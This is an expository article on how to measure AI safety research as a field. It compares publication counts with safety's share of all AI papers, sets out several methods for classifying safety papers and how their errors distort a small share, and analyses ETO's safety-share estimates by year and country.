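# Measuring the growth of AI safety as a field: publications, workshops, courses and funding

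## What the counts can show, and why a field can grow while its share shrinks

AI safety is a research field that aims to prevent artificial intelligence systems from causing harm. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) sorts the risks into three groups. Malicious use includes fraud, cyberattacks and the development of biological weapons. Malfunctions range from unreliability to loss of control, in which no one can direct or stop a system. Systemic risks, such as damage to employment or human autonomy, come from wide adoption. Safety researchers test models for dangerous abilities, work on alignment (getting a system to behave as people intend) and design control methods, which monitor a system in use and let people intervene. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues, 2026) says the technical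 work is meant to make AI "more trustworthy rather than merely more powerful", though researchers disagree about what else counts as AI safety.

People who ask whether AI safety has become a normal part of AI research usually count papers, university courses, full-time researchers, philanthropic grants and workshops (short meetings on particular subjects at large conferences). They also add up the budgets of safety institutes, the government bodies that test advanced models, such as the UK's AI Security Institute. All of these numbers can rise while safety's share of AI shrinks, if the rest of AI grows faster.

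### Inputs, outputs and signs of acceptance

Statisticians faced this problem with science in general long before it arose for AI safety. According to the UNESCO Institute for Statistics' *Measuring Research and Experimental Development* (2007), nobody can measure science directly, so statisticians measure proxies. The institute's slides show research as a black box, with staff and spending as inputs and publications and patents as outputs. The OECD's *Frascati Manual*, the standard guide for national surveys of research spending, covers only the inputs.

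For AI safety, the inputs are grants, public budgets and the people they pay for, and the main output is papers. Conference slots and courses don't fit well in either category, but they are signs of acceptance, because someone who controls a scarce place in the wider field has given it to safety. *Interdisciplinarity at the Journal and Specialty Level* (2012), a study of how new fields settle between older disciplines, describes programmes and conferences as institutions that a new field needs for academic survival. Without them, its members may have to return to the discipline they came from. Specialised conferences alone may not be enough. The study gives the example of science and technology studies, which other disciplines pulled apart because it never formed a stable centre beyond such local gatherings. By that reasoning, a workshop at a general machine-learning conference is better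 evidence of acceptance than a conference that safety researchers organise themselves.

It helps to ask whose decision makes each count go up.

| Indicator | Type | Who has to act for the count to rise |
|---|---|---|
| Grants | Input | A funder, often a charitable foundation |
| Public budgets | Input | A government |
| Researchers | Input | Employers, and people willing to take the jobs |
| Papers posted online | Output | The authors alone |
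| Papers at general conferences | Output and sign of acceptance | The authors, then reviewers from the wider field |
| Workshops at general conferences | Sign of acceptance | Organisers who apply, and a committee that selects |
| University courses | Sign of acceptance | Lecturers and their departments |

A single wealthy foundation can double the grant total in a year. Its money may also pay for many of the safety papers submitted to a large conference, but reviewers decide which papers to accept, so the foundation cannot by itself double the number accepted.

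The indicators also change at different times. When a foundation awards a three-year grant, the whole sum counts toward that year's commitments (money promised), but the university spends it over three years and may publish the resulting papers even later. If funding jumps and the number of papers doesn't, the papers may still be on their way, or the money may have gone to higher salaries or computing, in which case the extra papers will not come.

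A close match between money and papers also doesn't show that one caused the other. *Publish or Patent* (2011), a statistical study of national research funding, points out that inputs and outputs all tend to increase with a country's size and with time. They therefore correlate whether or not one causes another, and regression cannot prove that an input produced an output. The problem is worse for a young field in which every number is rising.

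### Growth and share

Let S be the number of safety papers in a year and A the number of all AI papers in the same year, safety papers included. Safety's share is

share = S / A

The same definition works for money or people, provided that S and A refer to the same period and the same kind of thing. Now suppose that over some period safety grows by a fraction gS and all of AI by a fraction gA, so that growth of 25% means 0.25. The new count of safety papers is S × (1 + gS), the new count of AI papers is A × (1 + gA), and the new share is the one divided by the other. Dividing the new share by the old one cancels S and A:

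new share / old share = (1 + gS) / (1 + gA)

The starting sizes cancel out, so whether the share rises or falls depends only on which of the two growth rates is larger. It can't be determined from the growth rate for safety alone. With constant yearly rates over n years, the right-hand side is raised to the power n, so small differences between the rates compound.

In a hypothetical example, safety starts with 500 of 10,000 AI papers and grows quickly, at 25% a year, while AI as a whole grows 35% a year. Safety publishes more papers each year, but its share falls from the initial 5%.

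| Year | Safety papers | All AI papers | Safety's share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 500 | 10,000 | 5.0% |
| 1 | 625 | 13,500 | 4.6% |
| 2 | 781 | 18,225 | 4.3% |
| 3 | 977 | 24,604 | 4.0% |
| 4 | 1,221 | 33,215 | 3.7% |
| 5 | 1,526 | 44,840 | 3.4% |

After five years, there are 3.05 times as many safety papers and 4.48 times as many AI papers overall, so safety's share has fallen to 68% of its starting value (3.05 / 4.48). There were 19 other AI papers for each safety paper at the start, and there are about 28 at the end. If these growth rates held, the share would halve roughly every nine years, even though the number of safety papers would reach a new high every year.

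An analyst can report these figures accurately and still hide the decline in share. "Safety research tripled" is correct but omits the faster growth of AI research as a whole. Adding up all six years before dividing gives a pooled share of 3.9%, which is also correct but doesn't show whether the share rose, fell or stayed flat. The fall from 5.0% to 3.4% can also be reported as either 1.6 percentage points or 32% of the starting share.

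*Publish or Patent* recounts a well-known case outside AI, in which the United States increased its investment in research while its share of the world's publications went into long-term decline. The researcher Shelton called this "the American Paradox". A country's share falls whenever the world total grows faster than its own output, so the share can fall even while its scientists publish more than ever.

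Whether the share or the absolute number matters depends on what one wants to know. If the open problems in safety are a more or less fixed list, a thousand researchers will get through more of it than a hundred, however many other people are building chatbots. If each new kind of AI system brings new hazards, the work grows along with AI, and a constant number of safety researchers falls behind. Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues lean towards the second view when they call for investment so that safety research "keeps pace with capabilities advancement". A paper count is a crude measure of that pace, since ten capable researchers on the right problem may do more than a hundred on the wrong one. The share is the right measure of safety's place within AI, however, because that place is relative. A doctoral student choosing a subject, or a department with one post to fill, considers safety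 alongside the rest of AI.

### Three findings that the evidence must tell apart

The evidence could show that safety is growing while its share of AI shrinks, as in the invented example. Safety's counts would rise, but its share would fall on every measure that has a matching count for all of AI. This is the easiest outcome to recognise if someone has counted all of AI as carefully as safety. Without that count it is easy to miss, and safety organisations have little reason to track work outside their own field.

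A rising share is harder to read, because two quite different processes can produce it. The growth may come from dedicated safety organisations: the institutes, training programmes and funders whose stated purpose is AI safety. Or it may come from the wider field, from ordinary university groups and companies that take up safety questions among their other work. To separate these, split the safety papers into those with a dedicated organisation behind them (D) and those from elsewhere (W). The share then splits as well:

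S / A = D / A + W / A

Suppose, again with invented figures, that AI papers double from 10,000 to 20,000 and safety's share goes from 5% to 8%.

| | At the start | Dedicated organisations drive the growth | The wider field drives the growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| All AI papers | 10,000 | 20,000 | 20,000 |
| Safety papers | 500 | 1,600 | 1,600 |
| Dedicated organisations' safety papers | 200 | 1,200 | 400 |
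| Other safety papers | 300 | 400 | 1,200 |
| Safety's share of AI | 5% | 8% | 8% |
| Other safety papers as a share of AI | 3% | 2% | 6% |
| Other safety papers as a share of safety | 60% | 25% | 75% |

The headline share is 8% in both cases. When dedicated organisations drive the growth, however, safety's share of activity in the rest of AI falls from 3% to 2%, and the rise depends on a few institutions and their funders. Safety work would probably survive the loss of any one funder if the wider field were driving the growth.

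Growth in AI safety counts as mainstreaming only if the wider field drives it. This means that safety's share of AI activity rises, and that a growing part of safety work comes from people and money outside the dedicated safety organisations. One condition can hold without the other. Outsiders might write a growing fraction of safety papers while safety's share of AI activity falls. Or outsiders might give more of their attention to safety than before while the dedicated organisations grow faster still. The second case fails the definition but does not show that the wider field is indifferent, so the two bottom rows of the table should be read together.

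Sorting real papers into D and W takes judgement. A professor at an ordinary university who works on a safety foundation's grant is an outsider by employer but an insider by funding. A large AI company's safety team counts as outside because safety is not the company's stated purpose, but its members may have trained in a dedicated programme. An analyst who looks only at employers will find more mainstreaming than one who also reads the acknowledgements.

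Patterns of authorship and citation are a second way to recognise a dedicated community. Milojević and Leydesdorff (2012), in *Information Metrics (iMetrics)*, asked whether the quantitative study of publications had become its own specialty within information science. In their view, a specialty needs both a distinct subject matter and a social identity, with members who have much stronger ties to one another than to outsiders, even if they sit in different departments. They took articles from three journals, separated those on the specialty from the general ones, and looked for a core of researchers with a common vocabulary and literature. In AI safety, a closed community would appear as the same names recurring from year to year and citing each other. If safety work spread into the wider field, many authors would have one or two safety papers among a larger body of other work, and citations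 would run both ways between safety papers and the rest of the field.

Growth from a dedicated community is no sign of anything improper, and may be how most new fields start. In *Scott Frickel on intellectual movements*, Muehlhauser (2014) interviewed the sociologist Scott Frickel, who with Neil Gross had proposed a general theory of why some intellectual movements succeed. They argued that a movement does better when it has access to money and jobs, places where members can have sustained contact with potential recruits, and a framing that fits the concerns of the field it wants to change. Frickel said it is largely mistaken to believe that the best new ideas drive science, and that the ideas that win are those whose champions organise support. He and Gross drew these propositions from case studies and offered them as a starting point, so they are closer to an informed guess than a law.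 Still, they make workshops and courses harder to interpret as signs of acceptance, because these are also places where a movement meets recruits. A new safety course may exist because a department has come to value the subject, or because a safety organisation wrote the syllabus and paid the lecturer.

### Activity and belief

All of these indicators are incomplete records of activity. The *Documentation* of the Emerging Technology Observatory (ETO), a Georgetown University project that tracks research trends, describes published research as a "single, incomplete indicator" of activity in a technology, because military and commercial researchers may never publish their work. The effect on safety's share of AI research depends on whether the missing work is safety research or other research. In the comments on Finke's *How much of AI labs research is safety*, which counts the publications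 of three AI companies, one reader objected that the companies seldom publish the research that makes their best models more capable. If they publish safety work more freely, the count misses proportionally more of their other research, and the measured safety share is too high. Finke had himself described the count as an accurate measurement of something with a doubtful connection to what one wants to know.

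Even a complete record of activity would not show what researchers think. In *Applied Evaluative Informetrics*, a book on the use and misuse of research indicators, Moed (2017) holds that publication and citation measures indicate attention, visibility or short-term impact, not contribution to scientific progress. He compares unthinking faith in these measures to magical thinking, in which people mistake a symbol for the thing it represents and expect to change the thing by acting on the symbol. The warning applies with some force to a label like "safety". If the label helps a paper win a grant or a conference slot, authors will attach it to work they would have done anyway, and the count will rise without any change in the research or in what researchers believe.

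Reviewers can accept a safety paper for its methods and interest without sharing its authors' fears. An engineer who publishes on making chatbots refuse harmful requests adds to safety's share, even if she does the work because customers demand it and considers talk of catastrophe far-fetched. A colleague who worries about loss of control but publishes only on faster chips lowers that share.

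## Deciding which papers count as AI safety research

To calculate safety's share of AI papers, an analyst must decide which papers count as safety research. ETO notes that the field has no authoritative journal and that the leading research repositories have no single category for it. Analysts therefore identify safety papers themselves by searching for keywords, following citations, training a classifier on human judgements, or having a language model classify each abstract. These methods can produce very different counts from the same literature.

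### Broad and narrow definitions

Much of the disagreement is about how much of the work on making ordinary AI systems reliable and fair should count. A broad definition covers robustness (whether a system keeps working on unusual or hostile inputs), explainability (whether people can understand its outputs), bias, fairness, alignment and catastrophic risk. A narrow definition covers only risks from advanced AI, such as misalignment, dangerous capabilities and loss of control.

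Counting AI ethics papers as safety research can more than double the total. *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research* (2025) compiled 114 safety keywords and 102 ethics keywords by hand, then used a language model to check every paper that matched at least one. Of the 6,442 papers that remained, 2,874 matched only safety keywords, 2,959 matched only ethics keywords and 609 matched both. Counting all of them as safety research gives 2.2 times as many papers as counting only the first group. Adding just the mixed papers, which need only one keyword from each list, would enlarge that group by 21%. *Whose Safety?* (2026) avoids this problem by reporting safety and ethics separately for 69,290 papers from ten venues, so readers can choose whether to combine them.

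Some definitions depend on why the authors wrote the paper. *RAFT* (2021), a benchmark for text-sorting programs, includes a task of identifying research on the safety of "transformative AI", meaning AI that would change the world at least as much as the agricultural or industrial revolution did. A paper counts only if concern about such AI motivated it, which excludes work the authors would probably have done anyway. The compilers of the *TAI Safety Bibliographic Database* apply a similar test by hand. One of them called some of the researcher Dan Hendrycks's work on robustness "very borderline" because it would probably exist even if nobody worried about transformative AI.

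The motive test suits the database's stated purpose of helping like-minded researchers find each other's work, but it is a poor way to measure mainstreaming because it leaves out safety-relevant papers that university groups write for other reasons. The compilers find papers mainly by asking safety organisations what they have produced and by following references in review articles, so the list would favour those organisations even without the motive test.

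### Searching for words

For *AI safety* (2020), an early count, Juric, Sandic and Brcic wrote 13 queries for Scopus, a commercial database of academic publications. Their query for adversarial robustness was "adversarial examples" (inputs altered to make a system fail). For interpretability, they searched for "interpretable" or "interpretability" together with "artificial intelligence". They adjusted the queries until about 90% of the results in their samples were relevant.

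That 90% measures precision, the fraction of papers labelled safety that really are safety papers. It doesn't measure recall, the fraction of real safety papers that get the label, which is harder to measure because someone has to find the papers the search missed. Juric and colleagues accepted that their queries might overestimate or underestimate the field, and they left out some topics, such as verifiability, because they couldn't find a query with clean enough results.

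They also defined AI safety very broadly. Of the papers they found, 929 had "fuzzy systems" as a keyword and 738 had "genetic algorithms", both older techniques that few people associate with AI safety. Interpretability contributed more than any other topic to the growth they reported up to 2019. That growth therefore depends on a broad definition, and we can learn little from it about research on misalignment, which they treated as a much smaller topic.

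Azmi, Abdul Rahim and Hassan (2025), in *Global Trends and Governance Insights in AI Safety*, used a much narrower search. They searched Scopus titles, abstracts and keywords for "AI safety" or "safe AI", covering 1995 to June 2025, and removed duplicates and unrelated documents. This left 608 publications, almost 82% of them from the last five years. The search would miss a paper on misaligned models that mentions only "alignment", and would include an older robustness paper only if it happened to use one of the two phrases. Some of the recent growth may therefore come from researchers adopting the label. Azmi and colleagues also describe the 608 as the most cited results. If they discarded less-cited papers, recent ones were more likely to be excluded because they have had little time to collect citations.

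Keyword searches systematically miss safety papers written in the ordinary language of machine learning, because a phrase makes a good search term only if it seldom appears in other AI papers. If safety became a normal part of AI research, more safety papers would probably be written in that language, and a keyword count would understate the change.

### Following citations

In *Exploring Clusters of Research in Three Areas of AI Safety*, Toner and Acharya (2022) tried to catch papers that use different words for the same subject. They looked for whole clusters of papers about safety instead of judging every paper. The clusters came from a map of the scientific literature that groups publications by which papers cite each other. The map is maintained by ETO, which is run by the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) at Georgetown, where Toner and Acharya worked.

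They began with keywords for robustness, interpretability and reward learning, in which a system learns what its goal should be instead of receiving a fixed one. They left out "distributional shift", the problem of conditions in use differing from those in training, because researchers use the phrase throughout machine learning. Next they listed the 42 clusters of papers in which at least 5% contained a keyword and at least half were about AI. They read 20 to 30 titles from each and kept 13. Finally, they read the titles and abstracts of a random sample from each remaining cluster and discarded any cluster in which fewer than 40% of the papers seemed relevant, which left eight.

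| Area | Clusters | Papers | Estimated relevant share, by cluster |
|---|---|---|---|
| Robustness | 3 | 6,154 | 79% to 96% |
| Interpretability | 2 | 5,004 | 79% to 86% |
| Reward learning | 3 | 4,039 | 62% to 81% |

Of the 15,197 papers in the clusters, about 12,700 are relevant by these estimates. But the estimates are shaky. For one reward-learning cluster, the main text gives the relevant share as 81% and the appendix gives it as 56%. Toner and Acharya were unsure about this area because much of the work aims to make robots more responsive to their users and has no particular connection with safety.

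Toner and Acharya compared the 15,197 papers with the more than 1.9 million in all clusters mostly about AI, and inferred that safety may make up less than 1% of AI research. Removing the irrelevant papers would lower that figure. Including other safety topics and the safety papers scattered through other clusters would raise it by an unknown amount. They also found a cluster of 1,268 papers on AI risk and the future of AI, including Nick Bostrom's *Superintelligence*. They left it out of the total because it wasn't mainly technical, although someone with a narrow definition of AI safety might have started with it.

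Citation clusters are also hard to track over time. New papers cite old ones in new patterns, and a major update to the map replaced the original eight clusters before the report came out. Toner and Acharya list the nearest equivalents, but a count based on those today would cover a somewhat different set of papers.

### Training a classifier on human judgements

A classifier is a program that sorts papers into categories, here safety or not safety, usually from the title and abstract. ETO built one using a written definition of safety research as work that focuses on making AI systems do what their makers intend, with few harmful side effects, under real-world conditions. The side effects have to follow directly from what the system does, so a paper on how widespread AI might eventually destabilise governments doesn't count.

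| Usually counts for ETO | Usually doesn't count |
|---|---|
| Robustness, including adversarial examples | General improvements in accuracy or efficiency |
| Explainability | Theoretical arguments about what fairness or ethics should mean |
| Unwanted bias, and putting a specific idea of fairness into practice | Most research on privacy |
| Alignment with human values and intentions | Research agendas |
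| Monitoring and control | Most public policy research |
| Testing systems in the setting where people use them | Using AI for other safety problems, such as crime prevention |

The definition is deliberately broad, but it excludes some papers that a narrower one would include. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, a much-cited 2016 paper that turned worries about AI into technical research questions, probably wouldn't qualify because it is a research agenda.

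The definition only became a count after several further steps, which ETO sets out in its documentation.

1. Staff read the titles and abstracts of 2,806 articles and marked each as safety or not. Some of the articles came from AI research in general, others from conferences, workshops and code repositories with a connection to safety.
2. They added 15,000 unmarked AI articles and split the whole collection into a development set (15%), a validation set (15%) and a training set (70%).
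3. Using the development set, they wrote labelling functions. These are simple rules that vote on whether an article is about safety, for example because a certain phrase appears in its abstract. ETO kept only rules with a precision of at least 74%, which left 83.
4. The rules' combined votes gave each article in the training set a "weak" label, so called because it is a guess that no person has confirmed.
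5. ETO trained a statistical model on the weak labels, so that it could also label articles that the rules had never touched.
6. Staff compared the model's labels with human ones on the validation set. Precision was 73.1% and recall 79.8%.
7. ETO then ran the model on the English-language AI articles in its collection.

In the validation set, about 27 of every 100 articles that the model labelled as safety were mistakes, and it missed about 20 of every 100 real safety articles. The human labels are also debatable. CSET researchers independently labelled 256 of the articles a second time and agreed with the first label in 75% of cases. Much of that agreement could be due to chance. If 30% of the articles were safety papers, two people who labelled at random in that proportion would agree 58% of the time.

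The classifier could also distort measurements of growth, because some of its 83 rules depend on an article's publication date. Using the date may help to sort individual papers, since safety research is mostly recent, but it could make the model more likely to label a new paper as safety research than an old one with a similar abstract. The documentation gives one set of error rates for the whole period, so readers can't tell from it whether this happened. Outsiders can investigate, because ETO has released the classifier's labels for use with OpenAlex, an open catalogue of scholarly works.

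### Giving each abstract to a language model

A tracker published in 2026 covers accepted papers at ICLR, ICML and NeurIPS, three of the largest machine-learning conferences. Its makers gave each title and abstract to DeepSeek V4 Flash, a language model, with instructions to choose one of four classes:

- AI safety, meaning risks from frontier systems and misalignment
- truthfulness, reliability and explainable AI
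- ethics and fairness
- general capabilities

The tracker counts only papers in the AI safety class towards its safety share, so its definition is much narrower than ETO's. The model then assigns each safety paper to one of 17 subdomains, such as interpretability, alignment training or scheming and deception, and scores it on a 7-point rubric for how centrally it addresses safety. An analyst who finds the class too broad can set a minimum score and recount.

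A language model can use the whole abstract, so it can recognise a safety paper that contains none of the expected phrases. It also needs far fewer hand-labelled articles, as ETO found with a similar method that it now uses for papers on chip design and on large language models.

The tracker's makers acknowledge that its boundaries are fuzzy. They count interpretability as a subdomain of safety but put explainable AI in another class, although many researchers use the two terms interchangeably, so an author's choice of term could change how a paper is classified. The makers also revised their instructions until the results fitted their own criteria, and another team might have stopped revising at a different point. They published the instructions and the model's stated reason for each decision, which makes individual cases easy to dispute. Their announcement doesn't report precision or recall,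 so the overall error rate is unknown.

### Five sample papers

The table applies the published rules to five invented papers. The answers are judgements about how each rule would classify the papers, since nobody has run them through the actual systems.

| Sample paper | Juric's 13 searches | Search for "AI safety" or "safe AI" | CSET's clusters | ETO's classifier | Conference tracker |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
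| A defence that protects an image-recognition system from adversarial examples | Yes | Rarely | Yes | Yes | Probably, though it could go under reliability |
| An audit of a lending model for racial bias | Yes, if it also mentions ethics | Rarely | No | Yes | No, it goes under ethics and fairness |
| A method for training a chatbot on people's preferences between answers | Unlikely | Sometimes | Depends on what it cites | Probably, unless it mainly stresses benchmark scores | Yes if alignment is the aim, otherwise general capabilities |
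| A study of whether models deceive their testers | Only if it uses one of the search phrases | Often | Probably not | Yes | Yes |
| A proposal to license developers of advanced AI | Yes | Sometimes | No | Usually not | Probably |

Two methods can produce the same total while counting different papers. ETO and the tracker might each count four of the five, but ETO would leave out the licensing proposal and the tracker would leave out the lending audit.

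The methods can also show different trends. If researchers moved from fairness audits to studies of deception, the tracker's safety share would rise while ETO's stayed the same. Both results would be correct under their own definitions, but a reader who saw only one could draw the wrong conclusion about safety research as a whole.

Papers on preference training are the hardest to classify. Developers use these methods both to make chatbots follow people's intentions more closely and to make them more useful, often in the same experiment. Whether such a paper counts as safety research may depend on which benefit appears in the abstract.

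### How errors distort a small share

Even with a perfect definition, classification errors matter more for safety than for a larger subject. If safety papers are 1% or 2% of AI papers, mislabeling a similar percentage of the others as safety would produce about as many false safety papers as there are real ones.

The correction needs two error rates. Sensitivity is another name for recall. Specificity is the fraction of non-safety papers that the method correctly leaves unlabelled. The observed share then consists of the real safety papers that the method catches and the other papers that it labels by mistake:

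observed share = sensitivity × true share + (1 − specificity) × (1 − true share)

Solving for the true share gives

true share = (observed share + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

Suppose that a classifier labels 2% of AI papers as safety, with a specificity of 99% and a sensitivity of 80%. These error rates are illustrative and don't describe any of the methods above. The true share is (0.02 + 0.99 − 1) / (0.80 + 0.99 − 1), or 0.01 / 0.79, which is about 1.3%. In a collection of 100,000 papers, the numbers would look like this:

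| | Labelled safety | Not labelled | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real safety papers | 1,013 | 253 | 1,266 |
| Other papers | 987 | 97,747 | 98,734 |
| Total | 2,000 | 98,000 | 100,000 |

The classifier mislabels only 1% of non-safety papers, yet almost half of its safety labels are mistakes. The estimated true share of safety papers depends heavily on that error rate. With a specificity of 99.5%, the estimate would be 1.9%, and with 98% it would be zero, because mistakes would account for every safety label. Sensitivity matters less. Raising it from 70% to 90%, with specificity at 99%, only lowers the estimate from 1.4% to 1.1%.

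ETO's validation results can't go directly into this formula. Besides precision and recall, ETO reports an F1 score, which combines the two, of 76.3% for safety articles and an average of 82.5% across safety and non-safety articles. Together, these figures imply that about 31% of the validation articles were safety papers and that the specificity was about 87%. If the classifier mislabelled 13% of all non-safety AI papers, the observed share could not be as low as 2%.

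The likely explanation is that the validation set was unusually difficult. ETO drew some of its articles from sources connected to safety, where many papers almost qualify, whereas most AI papers are easy to reject. Specificity across all AI papers is therefore probably much higher than 87%. Precision could be higher or lower than 73.1%, because the irrelevant papers are easier to reject but there are also many more of them.

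Classification errors distort estimates of both the share of safety papers and its growth. With the same illustrative error rates, if the observed share doubles from 2% to 4%, the true share has tripled, from 1.3% to 3.8%. But if specificity fell from 99% to 98% while the true share stayed at 1.3%, the observed share would still rise from 2% to 3%. Specificity could fall if words such as "alignment" and "safety" became routine in papers about making chatbots more useful.

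The remedy is to check samples from the actual collection, year by year. Precision is fairly easy to check, since an analyst can read 200 labelled papers and count how many belong. Recall is much harder to check. In the example above, a random sample of 1,000 unlabelled papers would contain only two or three missed safety papers, too few for a reliable estimate.

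## Measuring safety's share of all AI papers

The most widely repeated estimate of safety's share, 2%, comes from ETO's broad classifier. The figure first appeared in April 2024, in ETO's *The state of global AI safety research*, which counted about 30,000 safety articles from 2017 to 2022. The news outlet Semafor, which first reported the study, took it to mean that people talk about AI safety more than they study it.

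ETO has since moved its six-year window forward twice. *Still a drop in the bucket* counted about 45,000 safety articles for 2018–2023, again about 2% of all AI articles. In 2026, ETO updated its Research Almanac, an online dashboard of research trends, to cover 2019–2024. *Announcing Updates to the Research Almanac* gives no new share for safety, but we can estimate one from the Almanac's country tables. They list 11,829 safety articles with at least one American author, or 21% of the total, which implies about 56,000 safety articles. They also list 459,932 AI articles with a Chinese author, or 25% of the total, which implies about 1.84 million AI articles and a safety share of about 3%.

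| Period | Safety articles | Growth in safety, first year to last | All AI articles | Share ETO stated | Share from the counts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2017–2022 | About 30,000 | 315% | About 1.2 million | 2% | 2.5% |
| 2018–2023 | About 45,000 | 312% | – | About 2% | – |
| 2019–2024 | About 56,000 (inferred) | 66% in the US, 365% in China | About 1.84 million (inferred) | – | About 3% |

The inferred totals are fairly reliable. ETO rounds its percentages, but only totals of 55,000 to 57,500 safety articles and 1.80 to 1.88 million AI articles fit the figures for all ten countries in each table. The pooled share for 2019–2024 is therefore between 2.9% and 3.2%.

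ETO's first "2%" figure was imprecise, since 30,000 out of 1.2 million is 2.5%. ETO probably rounded down again in the second edition. For that edition's 45,000 articles to round to 2%, there would have to be at least 1.8 million AI articles in 2018–2023, about as many as in the later and presumably busier period.

### How the share rose while the headline stayed at 2%

Safety's yearly share of AI research rose between 2017 and 2022, the period covered by the first edition, even though ETO reported a pooled share of 2% in two successive editions. By ETO's count, safety research grew 315% over those years, to 4.15 times its starting size. AI research as a whole grew 121%, to 2.21 times its starting size, according to ETO's *The state of global AI research*. Dividing 4.15 by 2.21 gives a 1.88-fold increase in safety's yearly share.

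The yearly figures in the next table are estimates. They are based on an assumed constant growth rate for each count, and they add up to ETO's totals.

| Year | Safety articles | All AI articles | Safety's share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2017 | 2,200 | 130,000 | 1.7% |
| 2018 | 2,900 | 152,000 | 1.9% |
| 2019 | 3,900 | 178,000 | 2.2% |
| 2020 | 5,100 | 209,000 | 2.5% |
| 2021 | 6,800 | 245,000 | 2.8% |
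| 2022 | 9,100 | 287,000 | 3.2% |
| All six years | 30,000 | 1,200,000 | 2.5% |

On these assumptions, the pooled share matches the share in 2020, so anyone who took it as the current level in 2024 was using a figure about four years out of date.

The only published yearly safety counts seem to be in DailyAI's *Just 2% of AI research is looking at safety* (2024), a press article that gives about 1,800 for the first year and over 7,000 for the last. Dividing these by the AI totals in the table would give a rise from about 1.4% to about 2.5%, which is lower at both ends but nearly as steep. If those counts are right, the four middle years must average about 5,300 articles for the total to reach 30,000. Constant growth would give a lower average, so either growth was fastest early on or the 2022 count was still incomplete when ETO made it. DailyAI may have read its numbers off a chart, so they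 can't show which explanation is right.

ETO's public labels for OpenAlex allow a proper check because they mark both AI works and safety works, which gives the numerator and denominator of the share for each year. OpenAlex is only one of the five sources behind ETO's counts, so the share could be higher or lower than ETO's, but a single version of the labels would cover every year. The classifier's date-based rules could still distort the trend.

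Our World in Data's *Annual scholarly publications on artificial intelligence* (2026) gives yearly AI totals for 2016–2024 from ETO's data. Its world total is the sum of country totals, so an article by authors in three countries is counted three times, and an article with no recorded country isn't counted. Dividing ETO's safety count by this total would therefore mix two ways of counting.

ETO reported an especially large jump in safety research in 2023 but did not say how much AI research grew over the same period. In the current country tables, safety research grew faster than AI research in all nine countries that appear in both the safety and AI tables.

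| Country | Safety articles, 2019–2024 | Safety's growth | AI's growth | Change in safety's yearly share | Safety's pooled share of the country's AI articles |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 11,829 | 66% | 35% | × 1.2 | 4.5% |
| China | 6,772 | 365% | 119% | × 2.1 | 1.5% |
| Germany | 2,588 | 139% | 43% | × 1.7 | 3.9% |
| United Kingdom | 2,471 | 119% | 48% | × 1.5 | 3.2% |
| India | 2,327 | 1,481% | 212% | × 5.1 | 1.2% |
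| Canada | 1,486 | 137% | 43% | × 1.7 | 3.4% |
| France | 1,159 | 109% | 11% | × 1.9 | 2.9% |
| Italy | 1,047 | 176% | 70% | × 1.6 | 2.5% |
| Japan | 931 | 130% | 14% | × 2.0 | 1.6% |

The last two columns are calculations from ETO's figures. India's growth rate looks high mainly because it started with few safety articles, about 65 in 2019 if its output grew at a constant rate.

The world share has probably risen less than these national figures suggest. China and India have the lowest safety shares in the table, and their AI output is growing faster than any other country's. As they make up more of the world total, they pull the world share down, even though safety's share is rising within both countries.

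### The leading countries and the falling American share

The United States has the largest share of safety articles in every edition, with China second, but the American share falls steeply from one edition to the next.

| | 2017–2022 | 2018–2023 | 2019–2024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| US share of safety articles | 40% | 30% | 21% |
| China's share of safety articles | 12% | 12% | 12% |
| US share of the most-cited safety articles | 58% | 44% | 30% |
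| US safety articles | About 12,000 | About 13,500 | 11,829 |

The counts in the bottom row suggest that American universities and companies are not losing interest in safety. Between the second and third editions, the window dropped 2018 and added 2024, and the number of American articles fell by about 1,700. If the data had otherwise stayed the same, American authors would have published 1,700 fewer safety articles in 2024 than in 2018. But the third edition shows American output growing by 66% between 2019 and 2024, so changes in the data must account for the drop.

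ETO changed the data between those two editions. In October 2025 it replaced its system for matching authors to organisations and countries. ETO's *Announcing MAC and Tool Updates* warned that corrected affiliations had lowered some counts, even though the new system added more than 3.5 million country affiliations overall. ETO also removed Web of Science, a commercial database, and lost about 7% of its publications as a result. It found that the loss was fairly even across regions and fields, so it should have lowered the counts more than the shares.

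The earlier fall, from 40% to 30%, needs another explanation because both editions came before the overhaul. One new year of papers could not have caused such a large fall. Suppose that about 2,000 of the first edition's articles were from 2017. If the counts for other years were not revised, 2023 would need to add about 17,000 articles for the total to reach 45,000, and only about 2,400 of them could be American. The American share would need to drop from around 40% to 14% in one year.

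Missing affiliations are a more likely cause, though ETO's posts don't confirm it. China's share didn't change and Europe's fell from 19% to 18%, so the ten points the United States lost went to other countries or to articles with no recorded country. The same thing seems to have happened in another dataset. Stanford HAI's *Research and Development* (2026), a chapter of the university's annual AI Index, finds that the American share of AI publications fell by three percentage points in 2024 while the share with an unknown country rose to 39.3%. Stanford's analysts attribute that spike to changes in metadata. Their data come from OpenAlex, which is also a source for ETO's collection.

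Part of the decline in the American share is real, however, though nobody can tell how much by comparing 40% with 21%. The 2019–2024 edition uses one method for every year, and in it all nine other leading countries increased their safety output faster than the United States did. The ratio of Chinese to American output rose by a factor of 2.8.

American researchers also show little sign of turning away from safety. Semafor reported that safety made up 5% of the 172,621 AI papers by American authors from 2017 to 2021, compared with 1% in China. The pooled figures for 2019–2024 are 4.5% for the US and 1.5% for China. Given the rounding and the changes to the data, the American share may have stayed the same.

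Safety articles are less concentrated among institutions than among countries. Carnegie Mellon University has the most, with 646, followed by Tsinghua University with 588. The ten most productive organisations together produced at most 8% of the total. All ten are general universities, research academies or large technology companies, so the biggest producers under ETO's broad definition belong to the wider AI field. ETO's tables don't show who funded the work.

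### Citations

Safety articles receive more citations than other AI articles. In the first edition, the average safety article had 33 citations and the average AI article had 16. In the second, the averages were 28 and 16. The current tables give citations by country, and safety articles have more in all nine countries that appear in both tables, ranging from 13 against 11.4 in India to 26.9 against 13.9 in Japan.

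Safety has this lead even though its articles have had less time, on average, to collect citations. The field has grown faster than AI as a whole, so a larger share of its articles are recent. ETO's *Country AI Activity Metrics* notes that citation data for recent years are probably incomplete, which would also disadvantage safety more.

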